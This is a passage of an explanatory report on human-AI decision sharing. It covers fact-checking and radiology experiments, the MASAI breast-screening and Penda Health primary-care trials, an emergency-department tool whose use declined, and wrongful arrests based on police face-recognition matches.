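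In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with the AI's probability on the screen. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. At particular probabilities, however, their accuracy differed from the AI's.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy from following the AI | Accuracy of people who see the probability, V(x) |
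|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 65% | 65% | 67% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI on statements to which it gave a probability between 33% and 69%, and worse on the others. The best design was therefore to give people the statements in that range and let the AI decide the rest.

The table also shows why people should see the probability for each case they receive. When the AI puts two statements at 24% and 81%, people who see those figures are right 76% of the time on average. If the tool showed the average of the two figures, about 52%, for both statements, people would be right only about 63% of the time. But V(x) is fairly flat in the middle of the range, so hiding differences between 40% and 65% reduces accuracy very little.

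### Five policies compared

In the second stage, 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each of five policies. The researchers had already used data from the first stage to predict the results.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without seeing its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
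| People decide every case and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide every case and see one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide every case without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Under the two policies without case-by-case help, participants still knew what share of the statements they saw were true. The researchers used the AI's calibrated probabilities to calculate accuracy on the cases it decided.

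The AI raised people's accuracy by 3.5 points, but people who saw its probability only roughly matched the AI alone. Dividing the cases, with the AI deciding those it was confident about and people deciding the rest, was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone and 2.6 points more accurate than people who saw the probability. Both differences were statistically significant. Also showing people the AI's probability for their share of the cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

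Dividing the statements between people and the AI produced 16 more correct answers per 1,000 than automating everything, which is a modest gain. It also cut the average time per statement from about 45 seconds, when people decided every statement, to 20, because people saw fewer than half of the statements.

The predictions were close, but people without the AI did better than expected, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also slightly easier for people. The method had assumed that difficulty for the AI and difficulty for people were unrelated.

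### Why people lost accuracy on the confident cases

When people fail to follow a confident AI, they may be undervaluing the AI's information or overvaluing their own. Agarwal and colleagues found that participants mostly overvalued their own. Of the statements participants rated definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they rated definitely true, 16% were false.

The researchers also fitted a log-odds equation like the one they had used for radiologists. An ideal reasoner gives both sources a weight of 1, but these participants gave the AI 0.8 and their own information 1.6. In the earlier example of an AI that gives an 80% chance of disease and a doctor whose own evidence suggests 30%, the correct combined answer was 63%. A doctor using the participants' weights would arrive at 44% and wrongly overrule the AI.

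According to the fitted model, correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would raise it by 0.1. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and it assumes that everyone combines information in the same way. Still, the analysis suggests that telling users to trust the AI more would address the smaller of the two problems.

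Effort explains less, because showing the AI's probability reduced it only slightly on average. The average time per statement fell from 48 seconds to 45, and the share of statements for which people used outside sources fell from 69% to 63%. The time varied more with the probability shown: participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. The quality of people's own information hardly changed, except on statements that the AI rated as probably false.

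Effort can matter much more in other settings. Agarwal and colleagues cite Dell'Acqua's 2022 experiment with recruiters, in which more precise AI advice reduced effort by nearly 40%. The recruiters did better overall with a less precise AI, so designers can't assume that more information always helps.

To estimate how much combining the two sources could have helped, the researchers trained a statistical model to make the best decision from each participant's estimate and the AI's probability. It scored 75.3%, only 0.4 percentage points more than dividing the cases. Because combining them could have added very little in this task, the experiment is weak evidence against combining human and AI judgement in general.

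### Three levels instead of a number

The policy with three levels is a *stoplight* design. The tool sorted the AI's probabilities into three groups (below 40%, 40–68% and above 68%) and showed the group's average, which was 24%, 57% or 81%. People who saw these averages did as well as people who saw the exact probability.

This happened because three straight lines fit V(x) closely. Along a straight line, replacing two probabilities with their average doesn't change average accuracy. For example, if people are right 75% of the time at one probability and 83% at another on the same line, showing the midpoint for both gives 79%, the same average as showing each probability separately.

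The task favoured tiers because every participant faced the same decision and both kinds of error were equally serious, so the same boundaries suited everyone. An accountant deciding whether to check figures would still need the exact number if the time at stake could be 20 minutes or 2,000. The tool showed percentages rather than colours or words, so the experiment tested whether people need precise information, not how they react to a signal such as a red light.

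If the designer's only goal had been to get people to agree with the AI, the best display would have had two levels, in effect "probably true" and "probably false". Agarwal and colleagues cite Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), who found that a two-level signal worked better than the full number when the AI already had all the information people had. Agreement is a sensible goal in that situation, but a bad one when the user knows something the AI doesn't.

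### Radiologists with and without the AI

Professionals might use a probability better than members of the public do. The experiment with 227 radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues, discussed earlier for its findings about double counting, tested this on chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For each case, the radiologists saw the X-ray either alone or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers measured accuracy by comparing each judgement with the average opinion of five chest specialists.

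The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history did improve their accuracy, reducing the distance between their estimates and the specialists' opinion by 4%. This shows that the radiologists could use information the AI lacked.

Seeing the AI's output had no effect on radiologists' accuracy on average, because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. The output helped when it showed high confidence that a condition was absent, but when the prediction was uncertain, it made radiologists less accurate than they were alone. Even where the AI helped them, they were less accurate than the AI by itself.

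Unlike in the fact-checking task, combining the AI's output with people's own judgments could improve on the AI alone. The AI's AUROC was 0.85, and a statistical combination of its output with the radiologists' own estimates reached 0.88. An ideal reasoner would have captured that gain, but the radiologists missed it because of the two errors described earlier: neglect of the AI (a weight of 0.26, against 0.88 for their own information) and double counting.

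From these results, the researchers calculated the best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI for one finding, an opacity in the lungs, assuming that a radiologist costs about $10 per patient. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, radiologists should take up to 51% of the cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's probability. At that point, this division leads to fewer costly errors than a radiologist working alone and saves about $4.90 per patient.

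In uncertain cases, the AI's probability hurt the radiologists but not the fact-checkers. One plausible reason is how much each group's information overlapped with the AI's. The fact-checkers could search the web, which GPT-4o could not, so their evidence was nearly independent of the AI's. The two groups also made different mistakes when weighing the evidence. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. This is only a hypothesis, because it rests on one experiment with each group.

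The radiologist study has its own limits. It used the specialists' average opinion as the standard for accuracy, which can differ from the truth, although the results held up under other definitions of that standard. The AI was an academic model from 2019. The radiologists had seen 50 example cases with the AI's output before they started, far less experience than daily use would give them.

Both errors might be correctable. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring suggests training people to reason about probabilities, or training the AI to focus on information that people aren't already using. The second idea would mean choosing an AI that is less accurate on its own if it adds more to what a radiologist sees.

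### Does a better AI leave people anything to add?

In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-4o were replaced with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model that could search the web. They kept the earlier estimates of V(x) and replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with Sol's on 5,000 of the statements, without running a new experiment.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
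|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide every case and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| AI decides confident cases and people decide the rest | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases that people decide under the division | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, having people make every decision did not lower accuracy compared with the AI alone, but with Sol it lowers accuracy by more than three points. Dividing the cases is still the most accurate approach, though by less than half a point. People decide about one case in seven, and most of those cases are near the edge of the range in which people are more accurate than the AI.

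Even that small contribution may be an overestimate, because the participants' advantage over GPT-4o came partly from searching the web, which Sol can also do. If Sol is still unsure after a search, the person may well find the same inconclusive pages. V(x) would then be lower for these cases than it was in 2024.

Sol's own accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%. The researchers examined 20 of its apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the dataset. If that share is typical, Sol's real error rate is closer to 5% than 14%, though 20 cases allow only a rough estimate.

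People advised by an AI can still do worse than the AI alone when they see more of its reasoning. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), 233 people checked facts with an AI that showed them its intermediate steps and supporting documents. They made some effort to use this material and did not follow the AI blindly, but they averaged 66%, while the AI alone scored 70%. The study used only ten selected tasks, so the result depends heavily on the three or so that the AI got wrong.

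None of these comparisons pairs professionals with a leading 2026 model. Joint work looks more promising in the more recent studies of specialists described earlier, where radiologists reading knee scans with AI and historians restoring texts with Aeneas both did better than the AI alone. These were small studies of specialised tools. In both, as in the chest X-ray study, the experts brought something to the case, such as a medical history or knowledge of similar texts. A member of the public checking a claim from Wikipedia has no such advantage over an AI trained on Wikipedia.

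### The case against automating confident decisions

Suppose a hospital accepts these figures. It might still have reasons to keep a person involved in the cases where the AI is confident.

One reason is that a patient or a defendant may want a person to answer for the decision and be able to reconsider it, and some laws require this. Agarwal and colleagues allow for this preference by also finding the best design when people must decide every case. This requirement lowered accuracy by 2.6 points in their experiment, and would lower it by nearly 4 with Sol. Some institutions should accept that loss. But the fact-checkers spent the least time on the cases where the AI was most confident, so a signature on those cases may not mean that anyone thought about them. An organisation could instead take responsibility for the threshold it sets, and let people appeal to a human reviewer.

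A second worry is the rare confident error. Of 1,000 outputs at a calibrated 95%, 50 are wrong, and under automation nobody checks them. A reviewer wouldn't necessarily help. One who corrects 20 of the 50 errors but overturns 30 of the 950 right answers leaves 60 errors. Ignoring the reviewer's time, the review is still worthwhile if each error it corrects is more than 1.5 times as harmful as each one it introduces. That could easily be true if it corrects missed cancers and introduces false alarms. The comparison of V(x) with max(x, 1 − x) counts all errors equally, so a hospital would have to repeat it using its own weights for the harm each kind of error does. It might then automate confident findings of disease but not confident all-clears, or the reverse.

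The division also depends on the AI staying calibrated. Conditions change when a hospital buys a new scanner, or when people who spread false claims learn which wording the AI accepts. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a designer can recalibrate the AI as conditions slowly shift, but this requires cases with known answers. Automation tends to remove these cases, because nobody checks the confident outputs any more. A service can get them back by sending a random sample to reviewers who don't see the AI's answer. If 300 sampled outputs have an average confidence of 90%, about 30 should be wrong, and 45 errors would be a strong sign that something had changed. Keeping a person on every case is not a reliable substitute, since most physicians in the heart-sound study never reported that their AI had got worse.

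The objection with the least evidence for or against it is that dividing the cases may erode people's skill. Under the division, people see only the cases that the AI finds hard, and they see fewer of them as the AI improves. A trainee radiologist who never reads an ordinary healthy chest scan may become worse at recognising an abnormal one. V(x) would then fall, and the hospital would be relying on an estimate made when its staff had more practice. The fact-checking experiment was too short to test this, since the typical participant finished its first stage in 44 minutes. Letting the AI advise on every case may also erode skill, because people put in less effort when it is confident. The random sample would help here too, if trainees read those scans unaided and then learned the right answer.

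## Trials in clinics where risk levels set the response

A clinic can also use an AI's confidence to decide how much attention each case gets, without letting the AI decide any case alone. The AI sorts cases into levels, and each level has a set response, such as a second reader or an alert that interrupts the clinician. Researchers have tested two such systems in randomised trials, one in Swedish breast screening and one in a chain of Kenyan clinics, and followed the patients afterwards.

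### One radiologist or two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), but many countries are short of radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested whether an AI could pick out the mammograms that need only one reader. From April 2021 to December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to either AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists without AI.

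The AI, a commercial system called Transpara, scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 to 10, the AI also marked suspicious areas on the image. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reported what the radiologists found at each level among about the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

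| AI score | Radiologists | Marks on the image | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | No | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | Yes | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | Yes | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The score is a rank, not a probability. The system was designed to give each score to about a tenth of examinations, so a 10 means an examination is among the most suspicious. Radiologists found cancer in only one in 14 of the women whose examinations scored 10.

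Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 examinations an hour. At that speed, finding one cancer took about 100 hours of reading at scores 1–7, four hours at scores 8–9 and just over half an hour at score 10, even with two readers. The lowest scores are therefore the obvious place to save more time, perhaps by having nobody read those examinations. MASAI didn't test leaving them unread, which could have missed six cancers in this sample.

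The radiologists saw the AI's score from the start, but they read the image themselves before switching on the marks that showed where to look. Lång and colleagues wanted to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI", whereas most designers try to limit automation bias. They expected low scores to make radiologists slower to call a finding suspicious, which would prevent false alarms, and a score of 10 to make them quicker, which would prevent missed cancers. A Bayesian reasoner responds to a change in the base rate in the same way. However, the AI computes its score from the same image, so a radiologist who notices a shadow and then allows for the score may count the shadow twice.

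The radiologists didn't always defer to the AI. They were told to recall every woman in the top 1% of scores for more tests, except for obvious false alarms. They recalled only 189 of the 490 women, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. Nobody could know whether they were right to clear the other 301 until enough time had passed for missed cancers to appear.

### What MASAI found

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening and the radiologists' workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the final results, adding the cancers that screening had not found.

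| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and false alarms were about equally common in both groups.

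*Interval cancers*, the trial's main outcome, are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. They tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening.

MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, which aims to show that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. The researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, taking into account how much reading the AI might save. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, a ratio of 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Because the whole interval lies below 1.20, the AI-supported method met the non-inferiority margin.

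The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, and an 18% increase would be about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) nevertheless reported a 12% reduction as a finding.

Sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening found, rose significantly. It works out at 338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers, which are those that appear between screenings. Most of the rise in sensitivity therefore came from finding additional cancers, not from the fall in interval cancers.

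Some of the extra cancers would presumably have appeared at a later screening, and finding them early may help. Others might never have caused harm, and treating those would bring only side effects. Hernström and colleagues found some reassuring signs. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and these were mainly small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The AI group had no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer, the kind least likely to progress.

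### Sorting, scores and marks

The AI group in MASAI differed from the control group in several ways. Most examinations had one reader instead of two, the radiologists saw a score, and some images had marks. The extra cancers might have been found because the marks drew attention to small lesions, or because radiologists looked harder at anything scored 10. Reading fewer examinations might also have left them less tired. With only two groups, the trial can't separate these effects.

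The trial could have measured what the marks added by comparing the full AI group with a third group, in which the AI sorted examinations the same way but radiologists saw the scores without the marks. A hospital would want to know this because the marks are the part of the system most like the outlined region in a radiologist's display, while sorting needs no display.

Another study shows that an AI can improve screening without influencing anyone's first reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had selected it. This did better than conventional reading, but it kept both radiologists, so it didn't reduce the number of readings as MASAI did.

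The MASAI result also applies to only one version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared that version with a newer one on past examinations. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. This halved the share of these cancers that would go to a single reader, from 12.9% to 6.5%. Even with this improvement, a hospital that updates the software but keeps the same rule is no longer using quite the policy that the trial tested. Both versions also gave more than half of interval cancers a score of 9 or lower.

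Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist who commented on the trial for Science Media Centre Spain, said that it covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that the radiologists had moderate to high experience. A less experienced radiologist working alone might miss more.

### A traffic light in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have about three years of training and often no senior colleague to consult. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes for mistakes during the visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

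In an earlier version, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that they did so in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations. The later version runs automatically whenever the clinician finishes a section of the notes, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and responds with one of three colours:

- **Green** means that the model found no concerns. A tick appears, and the clinician doesn't have to do anything.
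- **Yellow** means moderate concerns. A bell appears, and the clinician can choose whether to open the advice.
- **Red** means a critical concern. The clinician must read and acknowledge a pop-up before continuing, but can then leave the decision unchanged.

These colours combine probability with severity. Korom and colleagues write that red alerts mark cases with "high probability or severity of harm". A prescription that is 90% likely to be unnecessary could be red, and so could a 5% chance of meningitis. A combined rating is useful for deciding whether to interrupt a clinician, because the threshold for acting depends on both. It is less useful for deciding what to do next, because the first alert is a reason to cancel a prescription and the second is a reason to examine the patient again. AI Consult also gives a reason and a suggested action, so the clinician can tell these alerts apart,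 but it doesn't give a probability to combine with other evidence.

A yellow alert can also lead to a serious diagnosis. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate. Njeri listened to his heart and heard a sign of a congenital defect, which a specialist confirmed. A busier clinician could have ignored the alert.

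### Setting the thresholds

If a tool interrupts people too often, they start to dismiss its alerts without reading them, which is known as *alert fatigue*. Penda's first design had only red pop-ups. Testing showed that these were not a good way to raise less serious problems, so the team added yellow alerts. They added the green tick because clinicians were waiting in case an alert was still coming.

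AI Consult's model chooses a colour by following written definitions and examples in its instructions, not a numerical cut-off, so Penda adjusted the thresholds by rewriting those definitions and examples. The team made missing vital signs a red alert, because a clinician can't properly assess a patient without them. In early tests, the tool also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. These alerts weren't unreasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed how the clinics worked too much, so the team relaxed the rule on history. It also stopped the tool from recommending tests that the clinics couldn't do.

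Some problems came from timing. If a clinician dismissed a red alert while typing the next section, the dismissal triggered a check of the unfinished section, which could produce another red alert. When Penda tried checking the notes only as the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, the clinician had often already explained the plan and was reluctant to take it back. After the launch, so many clinicians were using the tool at once that its responses slowed down. Engineers cut the average wait to less than three seconds.

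Red alerts were still common. At the start of the rollout, the first response for at least one section was red in about 45% of visits. Njeri told NPR that clinicians may see five or six patients an hour. At that rate, a red pop-up would appear in two or three visits an hour.

### Whether the colours matched real errors

Penda tested the tool by giving it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics and comparing 39,849 visits. Independent physicians then rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how often the physicians found a clinically meaningful error, grouped by the last colour the tool gave that part of the visit. For clinicians without access, the tool ran in the background and recorded colours they never saw.

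| Part of the visit | Errors when left in green | Left in yellow | Left in red |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 14.5% | 22.7% | 33.3% |
| Tests ordered | 30.7% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| Diagnosis | 20.5% | 35.3% | 46.2% |
| Treatment | 33.6% | 54.0% | 68.1% |

The colours separated better notes from worse ones for history, diagnosis and treatment, but not for the choice of tests. Physicians found an error in a third of the treatment plans that ended in green, so a green tick does not guarantee that the treatment is correct.

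In the main part of the study, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from roughly 57% of visits to 49%. These rates are high, but they depend on a strict standard and on judgements that varied. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than chance would predict.

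The physicians also judged only the notes and did not see the patients. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and the clinics reached only about 39% of patients. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### When clinicians had to acknowledge alerts but didn't act

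Penda tracked how many visits were "left in red", meaning that the tool's last response to at least one section was still red. In the first weeks, this happened in 35–40% of visits whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Clinicians who could see them had to acknowledge every red pop-up, but that alone seems to have changed very little.

Penda's managers checked the alerts, found them generally good, and started coaching. Experienced colleagues at each clinic explained how they used the tool. Managers showed each clinician their left-in-red rate and how it compared with other people's, and publicly recognised those who did well. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month, too small to distinguish from chance, to 13% afterwards. Coaching may not explain all of the improvement,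 because Penda also made the tool faster and adjusted its alerts around the same time.

Clinicians in the AI group also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of visits with a red first response fell from 45% to 35% in that group and stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues conclude that the tool trained clinicians to avoid common mistakes.

Another possibility is that clinicians learned to write notes the model wouldn't flag red. The left-in-red rate measures agreement with the AI, and rewarding agreement can encourage clinicians to change their notes without changing the care. The fall in physician-rated errors suggests that care did improve, but those physicians saw only the notes too.

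### A trial that counted treatment failures

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) studied effects on patients in a separate randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a patient returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis.

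Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial did not show a benefit.

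The raw percentages slightly favour the control group, while the adjusted result favours the AI. An uneven spread of patients across clinics probably explains this. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. Another, Pipeline, supplied 2% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at some clinics for reasons unrelated to the tool, the group with more patients there will look worse. An invented example with two clinics shows how the direction can reverse:

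| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 20 of 400 (5.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 36 of 3,600 (1.0%) | 24 of 3,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 56 of 4,000 (1.4%) | 64 of 4,000 (1.6%) |

The tool reduces failures at both clinics, but its total is higher because more of its patients came from the first clinic. In the real trial, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, which fits this explanation, but each estimate was very uncertain. The adjusted result is therefore the better guide to the tool's effect. NPR described it as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. A listener could easily assume that fewer patients in the AI group had a treatment failure, but eight more did than in the comparison group.

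The trial was too small to show whether the tool reduced failures. Its designers had planned to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. The adjusted results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

Physicians who rated a sample of 2,000 visits were more likely to score the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes highly when the clinical officer had the tool, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for each. But clinical officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the higher scores may partly reflect the AI's writing rather than better care. The trial found no clear difference in whether patients received the right antibiotics or antimalarials.

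The trial also began only four days after the earlier study ended, in largely the same clinics, so some control-group officers may already have used AI Consult and learned from it. If so, the trial would have underestimated the tool's effect.

### Good advice that clinicians didn't follow

Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel also judged whether each of these choices was clinically justified, and Agweyu and colleagues published a diagram of these judgments.

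| What the clinical officer did | Alerts | Choices the panel considered justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

The panel considered 716 of the 1,000 choices unjustified, and in 701 of those, the officer had followed the advice only partly or not at all. The main problem with red alerts was therefore that officers relied on the tool too little, whereas many laboratory studies have focused on physicians accepting wrong advice. The trial's researchers added no incentives to follow the tool's advice, which may be one reason officers so often didn't fully follow it.

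The panel may have judged the officers too harshly. It worked from records, while an officer might have known that a patient couldn't afford a test or had already gone home. The reviewers also knew what the AI had recommended, which could have made other choices look worse. A red alert might contain several suggestions, so an officer who acted on the most important one would still be counted as only partly following it.

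Safe and appropriate advice isn't always worth an interruption. Njeri told NPR that the tool's recommendations were seldom wrong but helpful only about half the time. If other clinicians feel the same, better accuracy alone won't prevent alert fatigue. Penda would also need to reserve red for advice that is likely to change what a clinician does.

The review covered only red alerts, so it can't show whether officers relied too much on green ones. When the alert was green, the clinician and the AI may have missed the same problem, and nothing on the screen would have prompted anyone to look again.

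### An emergency department where use declined

Clinicians may also stop opening a tool that doesn't run automatically. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes an early-stage test of SHAKED, a tool that combines several language models, at a specialist hospital. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the four-week study covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one of which had the tool. Reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, but the average stay was 4.9 hours in both units.

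Use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study. It also fell within shifts, as the odds that a doctor would open the tool dropped by 28% with each hour on duty. At that rate, a doctor with a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 12% chance six hours later.

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but fatigue can't easily explain the drop from week to week, since doctors start each shift rested. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have decided that they rarely learned anything new from the tool. Even within a shift, the department may have become busier, and a doctor with a growing queue has a good reason to skip an optional check. Doctors were still selective about when they used the tool, with odds of opening it about three times as high for radiology consultations, where they may have found it more useful.

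## Records of practice where an output was meant to be only a lead

Kenyan clinical officers were free to leave a decision unchanged after a red alert, and most did not follow the advice in full. Written rules in policing and the courts respond to the opposite worry, that people will treat an AI's output as the answer. They say the output may inform a decision but must not settle it. Case files, court rulings and one randomised trial show what people did when such rules applied.

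### What a face search gives a detective

A detective with a picture of an unknown suspect can upload it to face recognition software, which compares it with a collection such as a region's mug shots and returns the most similar photos. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes a St. Louis search that returned several people and a Michigan search that returned hundreds. Systems typically rank the candidates, and some show a similarity score beside each. The score measures how alike two images look to the software, not the probability that they show the same person.

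The size of the collection matters as much as the score. Suppose the software returns everyone above a set score, and a stranger's photo has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring that high. A search of 250,000 mug shots, about the size of the St. Louis collection, will return around 25 strangers. If there is a 50% chance that the offender is in the collection, and the software always returns the offender when they are, a name picked at random from the list has about a 2% chance of being right. Software that always returns its closest matches will produce a list even when the offender isn't in the collection.

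The order of the list can also influence the person reading it. The Post cites a 2012 study in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to declare a false match when the print appeared near the top of a computer's list.

### Arrests on a match alone

Many police departments treat a match as an investigative lead, which officers must confirm with other evidence before making an arrest. The policy in St. Louis calls the results "nonscientific" and warns officers not to use them as the sole basis for any decision.

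The Washington Post compared such policies with arrest records. It identified 75 departments that use face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that led to arrests. The records from 17 were not detailed enough to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Of the other 23, 15 had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policy. One police report called an unconfirmed result a "100% match".

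The 15 out of 23 are departments with at least one such arrest, so the figure doesn't show what share of arrests broke the rule. Departments that keep and release detailed records may also differ from the rest.

In one St. Louis case, police searched with a blurry image of a man whose hood and surgical mask hid much of his face. They showed a photo of one of the candidates, Christopher Gatlin, to the victim, who had a brain injury and said he remembered very little. The victim first pointed to another man, then chose Gatlin after a detective prompted him. A judge later ruled that the identification could not be used, and prosecutors dropped the charges, but by then Gatlin had spent 16 months in jail.

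Even a properly run photo line-up would have been weak confirmation. Suppose a witness would pick the real offender 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time. A pick would have a likelihood ratio of 6 and raise the chance of guilt from 2% to 11%. But the software selected this suspect for looking like the offender. If a witness would pick such a lookalike 50% of the time, the ratio is only 1.2, and the chance stays close to 2%. The witness's pick and the software's match both depend on the same resemblance, so treating them as separate evidence counts one fact twice. Useful confirmation has to come from something other than appearance, such as fingerprints, phone location or an alibi.

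A correct match can also lead to a wrongful arrest. Jason Vernau spent three days in custody after software correctly identified him in a video from a Miami bank. He had cashed a legitimate cheque there the same day someone else cashed a fraudulent one, and the bank sent police the wrong clip. Checking the time of the transaction would have revealed the mistake.

The rule can work when investigators follow it. Federal investigators used face recognition after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, but they also gathered phone location data and social media posts. The investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions.

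### Why nobody knows the error rate

In January 2025, the Post knew of eight wrongful arrests, and the list in ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* brings the known total to at least 14. To discover such a mistake, a defendant usually has to learn that police used the software, and the Post found that only seven states had laws explicitly requiring disclosure. The complaint against Gatlin said only that he "has been identified". Someone who accepts a plea deal without learning about the search may never be counted.

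The number of searches is also unknown. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) found that police had arrested hundreds of people after a match. According to Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*, the records behind that finding covered more than 1,000 investigations over four years by departments in 15 states. Dividing the known wrongful arrests by 1,000 would not give an error rate, because some of those arrests were made by other departments and many other wrongful arrests may be undiscovered.

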